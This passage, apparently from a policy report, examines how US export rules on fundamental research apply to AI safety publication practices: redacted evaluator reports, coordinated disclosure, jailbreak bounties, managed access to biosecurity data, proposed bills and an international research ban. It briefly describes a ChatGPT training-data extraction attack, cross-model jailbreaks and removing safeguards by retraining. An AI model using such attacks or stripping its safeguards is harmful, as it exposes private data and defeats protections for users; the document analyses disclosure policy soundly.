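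The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but said the committee could still receive it in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December (Byrne (2026), *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Byrne's argument is stronger. White gave a good reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but a small group of legislators bound to confidentiality would not use it to build a rival model. The remaining risk is a leak, which the two sides could reduce by letting members read the report without keeping a copy.

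OpenAI had made the opposite choice on 22 November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published a record of how well the company's base models predict unseen text. He acknowledged that this would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought the urgency of shared safety measures across the industry mattered more. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) called the disclosure "great and rare transparency" from a closed laboratory.

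Outsiders used the data within two days. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's results. Log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. Legislators, safety researchers and competitors can all learn from this that something important has changed, but competitors can't learn from the figures how OpenAI did it.

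Some observers compared this with Anthropic's redactions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked OpenAI for accepting a real downside, and quoted the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's comment that it had shared "More than Anthropic did!" The comparison may be unfair, since nobody outside the two companies and METR knows whether Anthropic could have summarised its evidence in a similarly harmless graph. But OpenAI's example shows that a company can publish a measurement of its progress without publishing the methods behind it.

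OpenAI has not been consistently open either. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both companies sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, because they feared the findings could reveal trade secrets.

### Review inside the company

In most companies the employer decides what to publish and can withhold anything from outsiders. One advantage is that internal reviewers know the work, see it early, and can suggest a safer version instead of just refusing publication. An outside reviewer might not realise that a single setting in an appendix is what makes a training method work.

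The same managers often judge both whether a paper could endanger the public and whether it could harm the company. A manager who refuses a paper because it embarrasses the company can easily call it hazardous. The company could reduce this problem by giving the two questions to different people, requiring written reasons for each refusal and setting a deadline. It could also promise not to block a safety finding merely because it makes a product look bad. METR's right to disclose redactions partly addresses the problem for outside evaluators, because METR can at least tell readers that something is missing.

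The fundamental research exclusion would still not cover each of the company's findings until the reviewers cleared it, because the researchers would not be free to publish it before then. The company could avoid this for alignment work by giving its researchers a standing right to publish after, say, 30 days. Reviewers could then only give advice, protect patents and remove proprietary data that the company supplied. Few companies would accept this for methods that also improve their products. They might accept it for work such as tests of deception, which rivals cannot easily use to build a better model.

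A company's redaction of an evaluator's report is closer to the sponsor's review that section 734.8 permits. If Anthropic counts as METR's sponsor and removes only its own data, METR's conclusions can qualify for the exclusion. METR's own inferences would not qualify as long as Anthropic had the power to remove them too. Companies and evaluators could settle this by defining in their contracts which information counts as supplied by the company.

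### Warning developers before the public

In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the developer privately, gives it time to respond and then publishes. The finder decides when to publish and until then shares the details only with those who can fix the flaw. Software security researchers have worked this way for decades, often with a 90-day limit.

Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues followed this practice in 2023. They had found that ChatGPT, when asked to repeat a word forever, eventually stopped and sometimes began to print text from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI at the end of August and published 90 days later, in late November.

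Reporting is harder when a flaw affects several companies. Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, found that AI lacked the reporting arrangements that software security had built up. They made three proposals:

- Researchers would submit flaws on a standard form and follow agreed rules of conduct.
- Developers would run broad disclosure programmes and promise not to sue or ban people who test their models in good faith.
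- A coordination centre would pass each report to every developer whose models might have the same flaw.

The promise not to sue matters because many developers' terms of service forbid the behaviour that a tester has to imitate. A tester who risks losing her account or being sued may keep quiet, or post the flaw anonymously without warning the developer. The coordination centre would help most with jailbreaks, since a prompt that works on one model often works on others. It would also hold a collection of unfixed flaws that attackers would want to steal.

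Coordinated disclosure fits the exclusion well. If a team remains free to publish a finding and intends to, the finding probably stays outside the EAR while the team voluntarily waits 90 days. The team can therefore warn a developer in Beijing or Paris without checking whether it needs a licence. This changes if the team promises the developer not to publish without permission, because it has then accepted a restriction on publication.

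Some reward programmes require participants to keep their findings confidential. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single jailbreak that would make ChatGPT agent answer all ten of the company's test questions on biological and chemical hazards. Participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and their findings. The agreement is a sensible precaution for dangerous biology, but it puts the findings outside the fundamental research exclusion in one of the few fields where sharing them with a foreigner may need a licence.

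### Giving data only to vetted applicants

Managed access is for results that other scientists need to check but the authors don't want everyone to have. The best example is the DNA screening study that Bloomfield and colleagues cited, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues, *Science*, October 2025).

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous toxin or virus. Researchers used AI protein design tools to rewrite 72 harmful proteins, producing tens of thousands of variants that might work like the originals but had different sequences. The screening software missed many of them. The researchers worked confidentially with the software's developers to improve it, and the improved software caught about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely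 to still be harmful. Nobody made any of the proteins, so it is uncertain how many would have worked.

The published paper explains the weakness and the fix. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), an organisation in Geneva, holds the sensitive data and code. Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and why they want the material. Biosecurity experts review each request, and approved applicants sign an agreement that includes limits on sharing the material. The material is tiered by hazard, and IBBIS can release it more widely once the danger has passed.

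This partly solves the problem the bird flu board faced in 2012, when it could find no practical way to give full papers only to selected people. The authors do not have to vet strangers, and a rival scientist can check the result without relying on the authors' goodwill. But the institution needs money and staff for as long as the data remain dangerous, which could be decades. In AI, such an institution could hold successful jailbreak prompts, uplift trial transcripts or the training data for a deliberately deceptive model.

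Restricting access to data has a legal drawback, because restricted data do not count as published even if hundreds of people have access to them. American researchers who send such data to Geneva are therefore exporting something subject to the EAR. Most AI data would need no licence for this, but biological data might if they amount to technology for producing a listed toxin or pathogen. Switzerland belongs to the Australia Group, so the main difficulty there would be data on ricin and saxitoxin. An applicant in Brazil, which is not a member, could pass IBBIS's review and still have to wait for BIS to approve a licence before receiving the data.

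### Review by conferences and journals

Editors can ask for changes before they accept a paper, and they can find specialists that a small laboratory lacks. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, began requiring each paper to include a statement on its broader impact. It also asked ethics reviewers to assess some papers that had worried its other reviewers. The following year it replaced the statement with checklist questions.

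These measures make authors think about misuse, but they come late, because many AI researchers post a preprint before they submit a paper. By the time a reviewer objects, anyone may already have a copy. Rejecting the paper denies its authors some prestige but leaves the preprint online. Conferences also have many papers to review (NeurIPS received more than 20,000 submissions in 2025), and company blog posts don't go through conference review.

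Journals have more influence where scientists still care about publishing in them. *Science* accepted the DNA screening paper with part of its data under IBBIS's control, although journals normally expect authors to share the data behind their claims. If AI conferences did the same, authors would no longer have to choose between releasing a dangerous dataset and seeming to hide something. A conference could also ask authors to submit high-risk work before posting it anywhere, and offer a quick decision in return.

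Review by editors does not bring a paper under the EAR, except for any passage that the authors agree to cut and keep private.

### Sending papers to the government

The closest precedent for voluntary government review comes from cryptography. Until the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes American codes and breaks foreign ones, had the field almost to itself. University researchers then began to publish powerful new methods of encryption. In 1977 an NSA employee warned the main professional society for electrical engineers that some of its conference talks might violate the ITAR. The next year the government imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, and lifted it after protests.

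The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, wanted legal power to review papers on cryptography, but he also asked for talks with the universities. The American Council on Education convened a group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university officials and the NSA's general counsel. In 1981 the group recommended a voluntary scheme instead of a law. Authors would send their manuscripts to the NSA when they sent them to colleagues or journals. If the agency saw a danger, it could ask for changes and would explain why as far as secrecy allowed. An author who disagreed could appeal to a small advisory committee, and could still publish regardless of its advice.

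Davida, the group's only dissenter, argued that even voluntary restraint would slow research that ordinary people and businesses needed to protect their data. The NSA also had a conflict of interest, because better public encryption made foreign messages harder for it to read.

The NSA objected to few of the papers it saw. It may have used its influence sparingly, or authors with the most sensitive results may not have submitted them. Its best-known objection came in 1989, when it asked Xerox not to publish a paper by Xerox researcher Ralph Merkle on two encryption methods, Khufu and Khafre. Xerox, a large government contractor, complied. But one of the paper's reviewers had given a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and privacy campaigner, who posted it on an internet discussion group. Merkle presented the methods at a conference the following year.

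The scheme gave the government an early look at many papers without a censorship law, but it failed in the case where the NSA most clearly wanted something kept secret. It failed partly because reviewers already had the manuscript by the time of the request to withhold it. An AI scheme would have to begin before authors circulated a draft, which would mean asking them to give up early criticism from colleagues.

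AI research would also be harder to review than cryptography, which was a small field that a single agency understood better than anyone else. No agency could read every AI paper, and AI companies often know more about their models than officials do. But government specialists know things about weapons, pathogens and cyberattacks that AI researchers don't. A workable scheme would therefore cover only papers on those subjects and let researchers decide what to publish about general training methods and interpretability.

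Who reviews a draft also matters. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models for the US government, is part of the Commerce Department, as is BIS. After the June 2026 letter to Anthropic, a company might fear that sending the center a draft for advice would lead to an "is informed" letter about the method in it. The government could ease this fear by promising that reviewers would not pass drafts to export officials, but it would be reluctant to promise this for a draft that explains how to make a weapon.

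Officials may prefer to intervene before research is written up. In an unconfirmed Russian-language report, *OpenAI, Anthropic и Google остановили исследования по кибербезопасности*, Монахова writes that the three companies paused cybersecurity research at the request of American intelligence agencies. If that is accurate, the companies agreed to stop the work itself, which goes much further than letting officials comment on a manuscript.

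Under the EAR, research that authors voluntarily submit to US government review still counts as intended for publication if they release it in line with that review. Authors hardly need this rule when the government only gives advice, as the NSA did, because they are free to publish anyway. The rule helps authors who have agreed to follow the reviewers' decision, though their results may be subject to the EAR until release. It does not cover review by foreign governments, so an American team that gave Britain's AI Security Institute a veto over its paper would not benefit.

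### Which practices keep a result in the exclusion

The table shows how section 734.8 applies to each practice if the work is fundamental research and the result is not yet public.

| Practice | Who decides | Effect under section 734.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Research private by default, as at MIRI | The institute | Leaves altogether, unless the institute later decides to publish |
| Staged release of weights, as with GPT-2 | The developer | The paper stays in. Weights held back leave until their release |
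| Commercial embargo, as reported at DeepMind | The employer | Leaves until the embargo ends |
| Company safety review with a veto | The employer | Leaves until clearance, or altogether if the company refuses |
| Redaction of an evaluator's report | The company that supplied the data | The evaluator's findings can stay in. The company's confidential data never qualified |
| Warning developers, then publishing in full | The finder | Probably stays in |
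| Reward programme with a non-disclosure agreement | The developer | Leaves altogether, unless the developer agrees to publication |
| Managed access | The authors and the institution holding the data | The paper stays in. Restricted data leave until general release |
| Conference or journal review | The editors and authors | Stays in, apart from anything the authors agree to withhold |
| Voluntary review by the US government | The authors, unless they agree to be bound | Stays in if the review is only advice. Otherwise may leave until release |

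Researchers can influence some of these outcomes by how they set up review. An advisory committee can read the same papers as a committee with a veto, and authors will usually follow its advice if the advice is good. But advice won't stop an author determined to publish something dangerous, so a laboratory working with pathogens or weapons data should keep the veto and accept the licensing burden that comes with it. Advice and a short review deadline are probably enough for an interpretability group, whose worst outcome is that a competitor trains a model somewhat more cheaply.

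Managed access can't avoid the problem this way, because it is meant to stop recipients from passing the data on. The most authors can do is keep the restricted part small, publish everything else, and choose an institution that checks export rules as well as applicants' credentials.

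## What changes to the law have been proposed?

The fundamental research exclusion is a regulation, so BIS could rewrite it without an act of Congress. BIS could also act quickly, because Congress has exempted most export rules from the public comment that other federal rules require. Few recent proposals would change the exclusion itself, which is in section 734.8. Members of Congress who want less openness have mostly tried to attach conditions to federal research funding. Other proposals would keep export controls on certain files even after they are published, or ban some AI research. Several expert bodies would leave the exclusion as it is.

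### The case against open collaboration

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party has pressed hardest for restrictions. Taylor (2023) reported that the committee wanted to stop Americans from doing research with Chinese organisations involved in military work. The committee also wanted research institutions to get an export licence for some projects that use controlled items. This would go further than the present rules, which usually don't require a licence for a foreign colleague to operate a machine, because they can usually do so without learning any controlled technology from it.

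The Computing Research Association (2024) was concerned by another of the committee's ideas, making researchers account for the previous five years of their work. It said that federal guidance on disclosing foreign ties was not meant to criminalise conduct that had been legal at the time, and that existing agency rules might already cover that period.

The committee's staff and their colleagues on the House education committee set out the main argument in *CCP on the Quad* (2024). They accepted that open research is the right policy in most fields, but argued that in fields with military uses, a project produces practical know-how that never appears in the published paper. An American company may need a licence to send controlled technology to a Chinese university on the Entity List, but an American professor can help the same university develop something more advanced if the work is fundamental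 research.

The staff searched for papers that acknowledged Defense Department funding and had a co-author at a Chinese institution. They found 8,829 published over about ten years, including 695 on AI and autonomy. More than 2,000 had co-authors from China's defence research and industrial base.

The argument about know-how is persuasive, and the Corson panel had the same worry about visitors who spend a long time on a project. The counts are weaker evidence because a joint paper shows that people worked together, not who learned more, and the staff did not estimate what the American authors gained. In AI, Chinese laboratories do comparable work, so each side could gain useful know-how from the other.

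The staff proposed restrictions that would vary with the partner and the subject. The proposal would bar federally funded researchers from working with the Chinese military, its universities or certain defence laboratories on any subject. On "dual-use, critical, or emerging technologies", it would also bar them from working with the wider defence industry, in which the staff included Huawei and Tianjin University. After a grant ended, both restrictions would still apply to work on the same subject.

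AI safety research might count as one of those technologies. In its August 2026 strategy, the White House put "Interpretability and control" and "Adversarial robustness and AI security" on its list of critical and emerging technologies. If Congress used that list, the ban would cover a joint interpretability project with Tianjin University as well as one on hypersonic missiles.

The strategy does not mention the exclusion or the 1985 directive. The White House supports an open research environment in general terms, but it wants to ban fundamental research funding for high-risk entities, such as companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. It also plans automated security checks on grant proposals.

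### The SAFE Research Act

In August 2025 the select committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, proposed adding the SAFE Research Act to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8*, 2025). The act would bar federal agencies from funding university scientists who had an affiliation with a "hostile foreign entity", or whose research collaborators had one. The ban would cover affiliations from the five years before the application, unless the scientist or collaborator ended them within 90 days of the bill becoming law.

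The bill's definitions are very broad. An affiliation could be any agreement, or any research or teaching relationship. A hostile entity could be an organisation on any of a dozen government lists, or one in an adversary country that is subject to that government's "jurisdiction or influence" and supports the development of critical technologies. Every Chinese university is under Chinese jurisdiction, so almost any with a serious AI department could qualify. Collaborators include co-authors and former doctoral students.

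The SAFE Act would have left section 734.8 unchanged, and scientists could still have published freely. But for five years after a grant ended, they would have needed written permission to share unpublished results or "expertise" from the project with a hostile entity or a collaborator there. The EAR lets a professor send a draft to a co-author in Shanghai if they intend to publish it. Under the SAFE Act, sending that draft without permission, or answering the co-author's questions about how to make the method work, could have broken the terms of the professor's grant.

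Universities and publishers objected to the bill. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported their complaint that its "enormously broad definitions" would force universities to end ties with many foreign institutions to keep federal funding. The Association of American Universities warned that each agency would handle waivers differently and that nobody had explained how the government would use the data it collected on travel, gifts and conferences. STM and AAP (2025), two publishers' associations, said the bill treated a joint journal article as presumptive evidence of collaboration with a hostile entity.

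In October 2026, Moolenaar's committee answered critics of such measures with *How to Stop China’s Theft of Taxpayer-Funded Research* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), which draws on the committee's investigations, federal enforcement cases and inspector general findings. Evidence of this kind can show that some collaborations are harmful, but it supports banning those collaborations better than it supports a definition that includes most of Chinese academia. The SAFE Act allowed waivers, but a senior official would have had to approve each one and justify it to Congress.

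In a November 2025 letter published by AAMC, higher-education groups called the SAFE Act too broad and said it duplicated existing rules. They also asked Congress to limit another provision of the defence bill to collaborations directly related to Pentagon-funded research. A similar limit in the SAFE Act would have excluded much of the unrelated work it covered.

The Association of American Universities confirmed that Congress left the SAFE Act out of the final defence bill for fiscal year 2026. According to AIP, Congress extended a milder provision for a year. That provision discourages the Pentagon from funding fundamental research with certain Russian and Chinese institutions, but the Pentagon can still grant waivers.

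### The "quiet shift" and the SIRA Act

*Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026), from the law firm Mayer Brown, warns that new restrictions on research funding could carry over into export controls. Two companion bills from September 2025, H.R. 5253 and S. 2755, would deny federal money for fundamental research with a wide range of Chinese institutions, including any university that does research in support of national defence.

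Congress rejected another proposal, which would have required universities to keep track of former researchers who had done Pentagon-funded research on items under dual-use controls. If those researchers later worked with designated foreign organisations, their former universities would have had to tell the Commerce Department.

So far the changes have come through grant terms, disclosure rules and procurement law, and the exclusion's wording has stayed the same. A university may hardly notice whether a restriction comes from its grant terms or from export law, since losing federal grants could hurt it more than having to apply for licences. But most of these proposals would not affect an AI company that takes no federal grants.

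Moolenaar tried again in May 2026 with the U.S. House of Representatives' *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026), or SIRA Act. He and Senator Jim Banks announced the bill in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Unveils Legislation to Protect Taxpayer Funded Research From China* (2026), and it went to the House science committee on 19 May. It would prohibit spending federal research money on collaborations with organisations and people on US restricted lists, including the Entity List.

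The SIRA Act would be easier to follow than the SAFE Act because it relies on lists, but it still defines collaboration broadly. Choate's *Proposed SIRA Act May Signal Expanded Restrictions on Foreign Research Collaborations* (2026), a briefing by another law firm, says the definition includes routine activities. Moolenaar anticipated such concerns in *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement*, where he presented the bill as requiring the whole government to do what the Pentagon already does.

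The Pentagon has acted without a new law. It told 30 universities to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal funding, Peck (2026) reported in *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order*. The House Select Committee on the CCP said in a press release, *Moolenaar* (2026), that more than 80 collaborations ended as a result.

The SIRA Act had not become law by mid-October, when the committee was still arguing for it. The 8 December text of the next defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), would write the Pentagon's research security programme into law and again extend the limit on funding fundamental research with certain institutions.

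### A ban on AI research with China

Senator Josh Hawley proposed much stricter limits on AI ties with China in January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. His Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act would prohibit Americans from doing AI research in China or with a range of Chinese organisations, and would ban trade with China in AI technology and intellectual property. The bill appears never to have left committee.

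Unlike the funding bills, Hawley's bill would apply to companies that pay for their own research. It would prohibit projects based on the partner and the subject, so an intention to publish would not exempt them. For example, an American company and a covered Beijing laboratory could not work together on a public test for deceptive models.

Critics objected that the bill could cut Americans off from Chinese models and research that anyone else could use. Hawley argued that China would eventually use whatever its AI industry received from Americans against the United States. That fear is reasonable for military applications, but it is a poor reason to ban joint research on deception in AI models, because Americans benefit if Chinese models become more honest.

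### Files that stay under control after publication

Published software is normally exempt from the EAR, but section 734.7 makes exceptions for some encryption software and some computer files for making guns. Someone who wanted to restrict AI by content could model a rule on either exception.

Encryption software on the control list stays subject to the EAR after publication unless its source code is also public and its publisher has met any notification requirement. Publishers used to have to email BIS and the National Security Agency a copy of the code or its web address. In 2021 BIS dropped this requirement except for "non-standard cryptography", which broadly means methods that are neither approved by a recognised standards body nor otherwise published. If encryption software is still controlled, posting it online counts as an export under the EAR unless the publisher takes adequate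 precautions against transfers abroad.

This exception only covers software. A mathematician can publish a paper that explains a new cipher without telling BIS, even if a competent programmer could turn the paper into code in an afternoon.

BIS introduced the exception for guns in 2020, when it took over responsibility for many firearms from the State Department. It covers software or technology for producing a firearm, or the frame or receiver that holds its working parts. The exception applies only if the files are on the internet in a form ready for a 3D printer, a computer-controlled machine tool or similar equipment. An ordinary gunsmithing manual remains published information.

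The encryption rule now requires little of most publishers. The gun rule is stricter because it can require a licence to post a file, but it covers only files that a machine can use to make a weapon with little human skill.

### How an AI exception might read

BIS has not proposed an exception for AI. One on the pattern of the gun rule might read like this:

> Model weights remain subject to the EAR after publication if they are available online in ready-to-run form and the model can substantially help a user produce a listed weapon or cyberattack tool.

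That sentence would not be enough by itself. BIS would need a control list entry for the weights, since it rescinded its only entry for model weights in November 2026. It would need a rule that posting the weights is an export, and a licence requirement for nearly every country, because a public website has readers everywhere. It would also have to amend section 734.8. Otherwise a laboratory could argue that its weights were outside the EAR because they came from fundamental research, regardless of section 734.7.

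The comparison with guns breaks down because a gun file makes one thing. A capable model may write poetry, debug software and explain how to produce a toxin. To find out whether the exception applied, the developer would have to test the model for dangerous abilities, and export rules already make some of those tests harder for teams with foreign members. (A safe harbour for testing would help with this.)

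Another difficulty is that safeguards can be removed. A model that refuses every dangerous request in the developer's tests might comply after someone else retrains it for a few hours. If BIS judged models as released, the exception would not cover such a model. If it judged them by what anyone could turn them into, the exception might cover most capable open models, including those that safety researchers use because they can inspect the weights.

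BIS could avoid these judgements by setting a threshold for training compute, as it did in 2025. A threshold is easy to apply, but compute is a poor measure of danger. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less of it, so a dangerous model could fall below a limit that a harmless one exceeds.

Extending the exception from weights to methods would harm alignment research more than applying it to weights alone. Code for training a model from human feedback is ready to run, and the same code can train a model to refuse dangerous requests or to carry them out. A jailbreak prompt is closer to the gun case, since a person with no skill can paste it into a chatbot. But once developers have blocked a prompt, other researchers need it to check their work, so a sensible rule would have to end the restriction at that point.

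American restrictions would also leave foreign releases alone, including Chinese models such as Kimi K2.7, which could reproduce the Fable 5 exploit.

A notice rule modelled on the one for encryption would be less ambitious and easier to defend. On the day of release, a developer would email BIS a link to the weights and a summary of its safety tests. This would not stop anyone from publishing a dangerous model, but officials would know what was available and could warn the people most at risk. If BIS added a waiting period so that it could object, the rule would work more like a licence and raise the same constitutional questions as licensing speech.

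### The ENFORCE Act

Congress has considered giving BIS broader power over AI systems. In May 2024 Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and three colleagues from both parties introduced the ENFORCE Act. It would have amended the Export Control Reform Act to let BIS control exports of "covered" AI systems and require Americans to get permission before helping foreigners develop them. The committee approved it by a large majority, but the bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

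Until BIS wrote its own definition, the bill would have covered systems that could seriously endanger national security, for example by making weapons of mass destruction easier to build or by evading human control through deception. Most of the models that alignment researchers deliberately train to deceive are too weak to be a serious threat, but a study using a frontier model might have been covered.

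Open-source developers feared that BIS would use the new power to require licenses for releasing model weights. The bill did not order BIS to do this, and it would have left sections 734.7 and 734.8 in place, so published weights would at first have stayed outside the EAR. This only partly answers the objection, because BIS could have changed those sections later, and the bill was meant to remove doubts about BIS's authority.

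The ENFORCE Act appears to have had no direct successor in 2026. The Remote Access Security Act concerns the remote use of controlled technology, not the release of models. In June, the Commerce Department claimed authority over Anthropic's models by letter, without waiting for Congress. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the step unprecedented and said it created uncertainty for the cloud computing and AI industry. A new version of the ENFORCE Act could settle what BIS may do and explicitly protect open research.

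### An international agreement to restrict research

Export controls let research continue but are meant to limit who benefits from it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes stopping some AI research worldwide. They fear that developers will build superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, before anyone knows how to align it, and that it could then cause human extinction.

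Under one proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits computing power and research. The coalition would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need its approval, and it would monitor them. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide would have to keep it in a monitored facility. A cluster of 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

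The limits on chips would not be enough, because developers could still improve their algorithms. About half of the innovations that Barnett studied would have been possible with eight H100s, and the agreement would allow sixteen without monitoring.

The coalition would therefore also restrict research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. A method for training one model across many small, scattered clusters could do both. The coalition would class some research as "banned" and other work as "controlled", which means researchers could do it under monitoring.

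This would largely replace the test in section 734.8. An intention to publish would not make banned research legal, and publishing it could make the offence worse by spreading the result. Officials might review papers on controlled research before publication. Under the NSA's arrangement with cryptographers in the 1980s, authors could ignore the agency's advice, but reviewers under this agreement would presumably need the power to block publication.

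Alignment research would be the hardest to classify. Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until researchers have solved critical alignment problems, so alignment research has to continue during it. But some of this research, like training from human feedback, also makes models more capable. Putting such work in the controlled category would let it continue but slow its publication. Reviewers would also have to foresee where a finding might lead, which would have been hard with the induction heads paper.

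The proposal acknowledges most of the other drawbacks. The United States would give up its lead, inspections could expose secrets, and some governments might abuse the system. It also accepts that the political will does not yet exist. But it argues that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, and that a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. The proposal is worth taking seriously despite its drawbacks if the risk is anywhere near 10%, but a far lower risk would do little to justify such a large system of research control.

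### Checking whether researchers comply

Either government would need to know that the other was not cheating. In June 2026 Scher listed 28 ways to verify or support limits on AI research, without deciding which research to prohibit. He grouped them by target:

| Target | Number of methods | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Rewards for whistleblowers, interviews, search warrants, sting operations |
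| Organisations that declare themselves | 12 | Resident auditors, AI review of code, advance registration of research plans, prepublication review |
| Chips that owners have declared | 5 | Checks on training methods and data, chips that run only approved models |
| The spread of methods and models | 3 | Limits on sharing algorithms, and on AI systems that can do AI research |

Several of the proposed methods have precedents. American nuclear regulators have kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. Other methods need technology that does not yet work well enough. For example, an AI reviewer could protect trade secrets by reading a company's code and reporting only whether it broke the rules. But inspectors would have to be sure that nobody had tricked the reviewer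 or hidden code from it.

Prepublication review would catch mistakes by law-abiding researchers but not secret military work, which nobody plans to publish. It might even make secret work harder to find, because inspectors could learn a lot from open papers, and researchers will publish less if they fear the consequences. The International Atomic Energy Agency already searches the scientific literature for signs of undeclared nuclear activity, and Scher suggests doing the same for AI.

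Scher estimates that making frontier AI research a crime would cut the effort put into it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. The estimate is also based on the assumption that people do the research. Only tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so governments could watch them. AI systems that can do the same work are easy to copy and much harder to find. Monitoring AI systems raises fewer objections about privacy and rights than monitoring people, but inspectors have to know that the systems exist.

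### The case for keeping the exclusion

In a 2019 study for the National Science Foundation, JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government, examined foreign influence on research. It found problems, such as researchers who hid foreign funding, but recommended treating them as failures of research integrity. It urged the government to reaffirm the 1985 directive and not to create a new category of restricted but unclassified fundamental research. In a March 2024 report, JASON again advised caution about controls and suggested that the foundation identify sensitive topics as they arose instead of trying to keep a complete list.

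The National Academies reached a similar position in *Protecting U.S. Technological Advantage* (2022). Lists of critical technologies work less well when one technology has many uses and other countries can develop it themselves. They recommended that the government manage specific risks and keep the American research system open. This approach suits AI better than most fields because the same training method can improve both a medical chatbot and a military planning tool.

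The Association of American Universities says that Pentagon-supported collaborations add to America's competitive advantage, and points out that the Pentagon already has to publish a list of foreign institutions that cause concern. Universities can use the list to avoid the riskiest partners and keep working with others.

*CCP on the Quad* criticised such measures as too weak. It complained that the Pentagon's list of harmful talent programmes, which recruit foreign scientists, named only three Chinese programmes out of hundreds. It also questioned a system that relies on researchers to report their own ties. It suggested that agencies expand the lists and check what applicants report against public information, which would leave the exclusion unchanged. Agencies should try this before Congress adopts anything as broad as the SAFE Act.

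None of these defences of openness deals with a company's red team that wants to publish working instructions for a weapon. JASON and the university associations were concerned with academics and foreign governments, and the 1985 directive lets officials classify dangerous work they fund. Congress could write the exclusion into a statute so that BIS could not narrow it alone. Keeping the present wording would also make the lack of any exception for dangerous content harder to correct.

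### One paper under each proposal

Suppose a university team with a federal grant finds a training method that makes models more honest and cheaper to train. One co-author works at Tianjin University, which is on the Entity List. The team wants to publish a paper and the weights of a large model it trained with the method.

| Proposal | What would happen to the team |
|---|---|
| SAFE Research Act | It could publish, but the American authors could lose access to federal grants |
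| SIRA Act | It could publish, but probably could not spend federal money on the joint work |
| Hawley's bill | The Americans probably could not do the research with their Chinese co-author |
| AI exception on the gun pattern | It could publish the paper, but might need a licence to post the weights |
| ENFORCE Act | Nothing would change unless BIS wrote new rules |
| International agreement | Officials could monitor the research, review the paper or ban the work |
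| JASON, the National Academies and the universities | It could publish everything |

The SAFE Act, the SIRA Act and Hawley's bill would have no effect on the team if the co-author worked in Toronto instead of Tianjin, yet engineers in Tianjin could still read the paper on the day it appeared. These bills can keep know-how from a foreign partner, but they cannot reduce what readers gain from the published paper. The AI exception could keep some finished models offline, though a well-funded reader could use the paper to train another.

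The international agreement is the only proposal that would restrict the idea and require officials to decide how much the method contributed to safety. Under the SAFE Act, an agency could consider the safety benefit by granting a national security waiver. A method that made Chinese models more honest would be a good candidate, but a senior official would have to sign the waiver and explain to Congress why the United States was funding research with a university on the Entity List.

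## Could the US government lawfully stop the publication of an AI paper?

BIS does not claim that the EAR let it stop anyone from publishing. A licence requirement for posting model weights, or a ban on some AI papers, would have to satisfy the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts would almost certainly refuse to block an ordinary paper on interpretability or training. The government would have a better case for restricting model weights or a paper with working instructions for a weapon of mass destruction.

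### Why courts distrust censorship in advance

A prior restraint is a government order or licensing rule that stops speech before publication. Courts distrust it more than punishment after the fact, partly because the public can't judge a censor's decision without seeing what was suppressed. People may also censor themselves to stay on good terms with the officials who grant licences. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court described preventing such restraints as the chief purpose of the constitutional guarantee of press freedom. The Court allowed rare exceptions, such as stopping a newspaper from printing troopship sailing dates in wartime.

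In 1971 the government tried to stop the New York Times and the Washington Post from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam. The Supreme Court refused to block publication. Justice Stewart wrote that publication would have to be certain to cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Justice Brennan wanted proof of something as immediate as danger to a ship already at sea. Only one other justice joined Stewart's opinion, but later judges have used his words as the test.

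Courts can uphold a licensing rule if it limits the officials' power. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court set three conditions. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time. The applicant must be able to get a prompt ruling from a court. And the censor, not the applicant, must go to court and prove that the film should not be shown.

### The hydrogen bomb article

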